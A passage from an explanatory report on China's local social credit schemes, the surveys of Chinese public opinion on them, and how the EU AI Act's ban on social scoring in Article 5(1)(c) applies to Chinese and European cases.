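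The method is limited because many sites displayed only a selection of their records (Shanghai's showed ten at a time), and Chongqing's never responded. It would also miss a secret score, although a score that decided who could board a train would be hard to hide from ticket sellers.

### How Beijing reined the schemes in

Chinese lawyers were criticizing local scores before the central government restricted such scores. *Social Credit Scores as an ‘Everything Bucket’* (Han, 2019), in the business magazine Caixin, quoted a Beijing lawyer who said laws, not personal scores, should deal with misconduct. A local NDRC official asked for more tolerance and said local governments "should be allowed to explore".

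The NDRC mostly agreed with the lawyers. In July 2019 it stated that cities could use personal scores to give rewards but not to punish, and that a low score could not limit anyone's legal rights or access to basic public services. Later that month people.cn, the website of the party newspaper People's Daily, published an opinion piece against using credit punishments for every social problem. ChinAI's *A Backlash to Social Credit Blacklists?* translated the piece.

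Some cities had already changed course or soon did. Wenzhou released a scheme with rewards only, and Suzhou never carried out its plan to penalise online gamers through its "Osmanthus" score. Others were slower to change. China Daily's *Zhoushan to implement new personal credit system* (2020) reported in May of that year that Zhoushan would grade its residents and penalise those who sorted their rubbish badly or spread rumours. At the end of 2020 the central government threatened to abolish pilots that broke its rules. In December 2021 it also limited the kinds of behaviour the system could include, as Brussee notes.

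In 2021 Rongcheng rewrote its rules, cutting the deductions for individuals from 570 to 70, plus 30 blacklists, and banning joint punishment based on a score. Borrowers no longer lost points for missing a loan payment unless they also defied a court or an official order. Brussee says that residents now have to apply to take part, while Kuo says that they can opt out. Both describe a voluntary scheme, but more people are likely to be in it if they are enrolled by default.

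The new scheme may not be limited to rewards. Kuo found that most of the city's public institutions still required job applicants to have a grade above C, and cites adverts from 2023. This requirement penalises people graded C or below, however the rules describe it.

Where people had to sign up, few did. MERICS reports these figures for the first few years of three city schemes:

| City | Users | Share of residents |
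| --- | --- | --- |
| Xiamen | 210,059 | About 5% |
| Wuhu | 60,000 | 1.5% |
| Hangzhou | 1,872,316 | 15% |

Even fewer used the schemes regularly. The figures are several years old, and the later evidence is anecdotal. Brussee writes that German journalists who visited Rongcheng in 2024 found that nobody cared about collecting points any more. But the NDRC's action plan of June 2024 still called for more work on points incentives.

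### What Chinese citizens think

Surveys in China have found far more approval of social credit schemes than most foreign readers would expect. *China's social credit systems and public opinion*, by the political scientist Genia Kostka, reports a survey of about 2,200 people reached through websites and apps. About 80% viewed government and commercial schemes positively, according to the summary by Engelmann and colleagues. Approval was higher among older and better-educated people. An article for the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, apparently by Kostka, calls the enthusiasm of richer, educated city dwellers surprising and links it to the rewards the schemes offer.

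There are two problems with taking the 80% at face value. Respondents may have hidden their views because they were answering online in a country where the government closely monitors the internet, and Engelmann and colleagues question the survey's validity for this reason. Respondents may also have had different things in mind. Ohlberg and colleagues found fewer than 2,000 Chinese social media posts on social credit from the first half of 2017. Apart from reposted news, many were about how to raise a Sesame Credit score. Respondents who approved of hotel stays without a deposit did not necessarily approve of blacklists.

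Another possible explanation is that people approve because they have not heard about the repressive uses. Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao tested this in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022). In an experiment with 750 college students in three regions, they told some about the system's potential for repression, and support in that group fell significantly. Telling students that the system helps maintain social order did not raise support. In a separate national survey of 2,028 internet users, support was higher among people who had learned about social credit from state media.

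Fear of speaking openly is less of a problem in an experiment than in a plain survey. It should affect both groups, so it cannot easily explain why one group became less supportive, and it may even have hidden part of the drop. The participants were students, who are not typical of the population, but the result fits what happened in Suining, where few people knew about the scores and many readers were outraged once the newspapers explained them.

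None of these surveys can establish whether a national citizen score exists, because people can approve of a system they misunderstand or fear one that has never affected them.

### Loyalty programme or tool of control?

Brussee compares the surviving schemes to airline loyalty programmes, in which members can lose at most a few minor perks. He also argues that Beijing has little reason to score a mostly law-abiding population when it already has covert tools for suppressing particular dissidents. *Hobbling Big Brother* (Tsai, Wang and Lin, 2021) gives another reason to doubt a grand design. When Tsai, Wang and Lin asked local officials what the system was, one replied "I really can't figure it out" and hoped that the scholars could explain.

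Sarah Cook (2019), of the advocacy group Freedom House, sees local scoring as an extension of party control. She traces it to the way the party has long assessed its own officials, adding and deducting points and applying a "veto" to those who fail at certain tasks, such as keeping social stability. A 2018 finance ministry guideline on accountants' credit prescribed the same kind of veto and named Xi Jinping Thought as its guiding ideology. Meritown's list of severe offences looks like the same method applied to ordinary residents.

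This disagreement is partly about dates. Cook wrote before the NDRC's July 2019 statement, while Brussee describes what remained after the crackdown. The airline comparison is fair for a voluntary app in Wuhu, but not for Meritown's civil servants, who since 2020 have been able to earn their compulsory bonus points only by volunteering. Brussee's argument about motive applies better to Beijing than to a county government. Local officials usually lack the central state's covert tools, and petitioners are a particular problem for them, so they had reason to want a score that penalized petitioning.

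## How the belief is used in arguments about AI, and what the EU ban covers

People who bring Chinese social credit into debates about AI usually make one of three arguments. Some say that China already runs an AI dystopia. Others predict that it will, because the state has the data and the power and AI keeps improving. Others care mainly about their own countries and use China as a warning. China has no national citizen score, so the first argument fails, but other evidence can support much of the prediction and the warning.

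### China as an existing dystopia

The financier George Soros (2019) said in *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum* that China would gather all the information available about a person in one central database. Algorithms would then judge whether that person threatened the one-party state, and "people will then be treated accordingly". This was mostly a forecast. Soros called the system "not yet fully operational" and said that it would give Xi Jinping total control if it became so. But the forecast rested on a mistaken account of what China was building, since the 2014 plan ordered credit files, not threat assessments. His wider claim that AI gives repressive governments a built-in advantage over open societies doesn't depend on a citizen score.

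Other writers describe the score as something that already exists. *Prohibited practices under the draft AI Act*, a 2021 note by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes an AI-run score as "already in place in China", with people marked down for crossing the street at a red light. *AI for social scoring*, an undated page of an online AI handbook, states that a Chinese citizen's score determines access to health care, but it also describes social scoring as something the Chinese government has only proposed. Genicot (2025), in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, makes the milder claim that in 2014 China announced a project to rate every citizen's good behaviour with digital technologies and AI. China's 2014 plan contains no such rating.

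Rongcheng's old rules and the data-mining tools in Lin's study give such claims a small basis in fact, but they are separate schemes with different purposes and do not form a national score.

Brussee argues that the mistake harms people in China, because foreigners discuss a largely fictional score and ignore the surveillance that people there actually live under. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026) describes a new example of such surveillance. On 13 November 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and ten other bodies issued rules for a national "distributed digital identity". From March 2027, people who apply will receive an ID through a blockchain run by an operator authorised by the regulator. The rules encourage linking this ID to tax, transport, customs, digital currency and log-ins to online platforms.

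Chinese Human Rights Defenders, an advocacy group, warned on 4 December that the links could make it far easier for the authorities to connect a person's finances, movements and online activity. The identifiers are meant to be permanent, and the rules set up no independent oversight. Use is officially voluntary, but nobody can yet know how many people will feel able to refuse. The group did not mention a score in its criticism, and the police would not need one to trace a dissident's travel and purchases.

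### China as a forecast

Backer (2025), in *Smart Regulation, Smart Society, Smart Courts, and Smart Party*, offers the most developed case for expecting something like the imagined system later. He accepts that the original experiment "has fractured", but thinks that its parts continue in separate projects such as "smart cities" and "smart courts". He thinks this makes sense for a one-party state, because the government has to build the components of a comprehensive system before the party can coordinate them. If he is right, today's fragmentation is a stage in the project rather than proof that it failed.

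Daum also gives a reason to take the forecast seriously, pointing out on Verfassungsblog that China lacks the independent courts, free media and healthy civil society that might slow down a government experimenting with new technology. The NDRC's rule against penalising people for low scores is only policy, and the party could drop it.

Brussee is more doubtful, saying that the authorities tried something like a general score and found that it wasn't what they wanted. He also argues that a score covering everything a person does would be too opaque to be useful. As a corporate example, he cites Alibaba, which had the highest possible credit score in Zhejiang province despite its monopolistic behaviour and the government's crackdown on technology companies.

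Better AI could help officials collect and match records, but it would not solve the problem with Alibaba's score, which comes from combining unrelated conduct into one number. It might make the number less useful, because an agency that can search and summarise someone's whole file has little need for a three-digit score. A visible score can still influence people whom the police would never investigate, so a government that wanted to change everyday habits would have a reason to publish one, as Suining and Rongcheng did.

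The forecast remains plausible, though it is more convincing as a prediction of tighter, more automated control than of a score. Someone who predicts a national citizen score can cite linked databases and weak courts as evidence, but not an existing score that only needs to be expanded.

### China as a warning to the West

The philosopher Wessel Reijers, in *How to Make ‘the Perfect’ Citizen?*, defines a social credit system as any system of governance that traces citizens' behaviour through state or private surveillance, gives them scores, and rewards or punishes them accordingly. He says that, unlike an Uber rating or penalty points for drivers, a social credit score combines many kinds of behaviour, attaches to someone's character over time, and applies to the person as a citizen, not just as a passenger or a driver.

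Reijers argues that such a score would damage the civic virtue it is supposed to encourage, because people would do good deeds for the points. Officials can only score behaviour they have listed in advance, so the system would reward conformity. Once people need a good score to buy train tickets, they have to maintain it, which leaves them less free to take part in politics.

This reasoning is about what a score would do to people, so it doesn't depend on a national score existing. Parts of it fit Meritown, whose civil servants needed points for promotion. But Reijers also wrote that China was implementing such a system. Daum objected to that claim on Verfassungsblog, writing that Reijers's criteria were neither closely derived from Chinese law nor an accurate reflection of its practice. He said that treating China as "a blank slate on which we project hypotheticals" causes more confusion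 than clarity.

Daum also objects that exaggerating China's system works against people who want to warn the West, because treating that exaggerated version as the extreme makes anything less invasive look acceptable. A voter who pictures social credit as an all-seeing algorithm may see nothing alarming in a welfare office that quietly ranks claimants by risk.

Jens van 't Klooster, replying to Reijers in the same online symposium, used a similar definition but was less worried. He argued that markets also shape how people behave and reward virtue poorly, and that a rating system citizens designed democratically might even make Western societies more just. He thought the danger lay in flaws in the surrounding institutions, such as missing rights of appeal, weak privacy protection and opaque rules. He also distinguished a social credit rating from an ordinary punishment, which responds to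 one specific act. By that distinction, the judgment defaulter list is closer to a punishment.

The Covid-19 pandemic provided new examples for the warning. *How to Make the Perfect Citizen?* (Orgad and Reijers, 2020) opens with governments and companies tracing citizens because of the virus, then turns to China's model. Opponents of vaccine passes and central bank digital currencies have made similar comparisons. A vaccine pass checks one medical fact and a digital currency is a means of payment, so neither is a score. A government could still misuse them, for instance by monitoring or blocking payments, but that risk doesn't depend on whether China rates its citizens.

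The warning is better supported when it starts from cases outside China. Dumbrava, in *The Citizen, the Tyrant, and the Tyranny of Patterns*, from the same symposium, notes that government agencies throughout the world have enthusiastically adopted predictive algorithms and scoring systems. Europe already had such systems when its lawmakers decided what to ban.

### What Article 5(1)(c) prohibits

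The EU's AI Act bans several uses of AI outright, and Article 5(1)(c) deals with social scoring. A practice is illegal only if it meets every one of these conditions:

1. Someone sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it. The Act defines AI by its ability to infer, and recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people, or groups of people, over a certain period of time. The result can be a number, a ranking or a label.
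3. It does so from their social behaviour, or from personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts. Social behaviour is a broad term that includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules.
4. The score leads to worse treatment, or could do so. It need not be the only cause, and one organisation may produce the score while another uses it.
5. The worse treatment either happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. One of the two is enough.

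Much of this detail comes from the European Commission's 2025 *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

The Commission says the ban may also cover rewards, because favouring some people means treating others less well. This could make the ban stricter than the NDRC's 2019 rule, which still allowed rewards.

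The Commission's examples show how much depends on the choice of data:

| Purpose | Inside the ban | Outside the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding welfare fraud | Using a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social platforms | Using lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit |
| Deciding on a loan | Using unrelated personal characteristics | Using income, expenses and other financial circumstances |
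| Pricing insurance | Using unrelated bank data on spending to price life insurance | Using a device in the car that records speeding, if the increase is proportionate |

Two of the Commission's examples of prohibited practices resemble the scoring system that China is believed to have. In one, a municipality scores how trustworthy its residents are and takes benefits away from those with low scores, partly because they volunteered too little, returned library books late or put rubbish out on the wrong day. In the other, a government rates all citizens on their social interactions, online activity, purchases and bill payments, and a low score makes it harder to travel, rent a flat or find a job. This second example matches the supposed Chinese system in almost every detail, though the Commission doesn't name China.

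Police scoring can be legal if the data are relevant and the treatment is proportionate. The Act does not apply to national security, so only other laws would restrict a European security service that built a database on dissidents.

### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only public authorities and those acting for them, and only systems that judged people's "trustworthiness". The final text has neither limit. *Social Scoring Systems in the European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* attributes the changes mainly to the European Parliament's amendments. Grady (2023) reports in *Extending AI Act’s Ban on Social Scoring to the Private Sector* that the Council, which represents the member governments, was also pushing to include private companies. Grady opposed the extension because he thought it would hurt consumers. He also called the idea that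 China was implementing such a system a myth.

Rights groups wanted a wider ban. Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Ban Social Scoring* (2023), a joint statement, argued that many of the systems used to look for welfare fraud were themselves social scoring. The groups objected to lawmakers' plan to treat most of these systems as "high-risk", meaning legal but regulated. The final law only partly met the groups' demand, since it bans some fraud models and allows others, depending on how they work.

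The AI Act never mentions China, so China is not the law's stated reason for the ban. Recital 31 justifies the ban by the risk of discrimination and exclusion and by the values of dignity, equality and justice. The real cases that the European Commission compares with its examples are European, including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and a Polish system for profiling unemployed people.

China was part of the discussion, though. The European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body, cited Chinese practice when it called for a stronger ban, and a study for the European Parliament referred to China's "social credit score system". The 2021 draft used the word "trustworthiness", a common translation of the Chinese policy term. The Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that some people saw the ban as an attempt to claim the moral high ground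 over China while "potentially targeting a phantom". Genicot says that China "explicitly" inspired the ban. The text of the Act does not support so strong a claim, but the belief very probably influenced the people who wrote and debated it.

### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendments

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on penalties since 2 August 2025. A company that violates the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined. This is a weakness because the ban's most obvious targets include welfare and tax offices.

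National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban. The Dutch data protection authority started early, asking for public comments on the ban in December 2024, according to DataGuidance's regulatory news item *Netherlands*. It is unclear whether any authority has yet fined anyone for social scoring. Some researchers are still asking for a usable definition of social scoring. Rochel, a researcher on a Swiss project about the practice, told Swissinfo that the difficulty is "recognising social scoring for what it truly is".

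The EU amended the Act in 2026 but appears to have left Article 5(1)(c) unchanged. The main addition to Article 5 was a ban on AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

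More important for scoring, the EU postponed the Act's duties on stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, a public agency whose welfare model falls just outside the ban does not have to meet those duties, although data protection and discrimination law still bind it.

### Four cases

The Chinese schemes are outside the EU's jurisdiction, so no European regulator has had to rule on them. The first three rows below therefore apply the text of the ban as if each scheme operated in the EU. For welfare fraud, the Commission's examples suggest the answer.

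| Case | Is it AI? | Does it rate people over time? | Is the treatment unrelated or disproportionate? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgment defaulter list | No, a court decides | Doubtful, since it records an unmet judgment | Often | Outside |
| Rongcheng's score before 2021 | Apparently not; officials applied a points table | Yes | Yes | Outside, unless AI produced the score |
| China's A to D company grades | Not necessarily; published rules set the grades | No, it rates companies | Possibly | Outside in principle |
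| European welfare-fraud risk model | Yes, if it learns patterns from data | Usually | Depends on the data and the consequences | Inside if the data are irrelevant or the treatment is excessive |

The EU ban fits the system people believe China has much better than the one it actually has. The Commission's hypothetical government meets every condition of the ban. China's court list keeps millions of people off planes, and its penalties can be far out of proportion to the debt, but it does not meet the first condition because courts rather than AI decide who goes on it.

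Rongcheng's old score falls outside the EU ban because it didn't use AI to add up the points, although residents would have lost the same benefits if it had. If a European city copied the scheme and used AI to do the scoring, it would be very close to the municipality in the Commission's example. The company grades would come under the ban only if they were built from ratings of individual people, such as a firm's employees, and directly affected those people.

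Of the four models, only the welfare model could fall under the ban as it stands. An agency can break the law without stopping anyone's benefits, because even choosing someone for an extra inspection can count as unfavourable treatment.

In November 2021, China and UNESCO's other member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, under which governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Brussee remarks that this must have puzzled people who thought China was already scoring everyone. The gap between the belief and the actual system also helps explain China's support, since Beijing could agree to the part about scoring without giving up its blacklists or company grades. But the recommendation is not binding, and China has continued mass surveillance, which the same sentence rules out, so its support is poor evidence of what it does at home.
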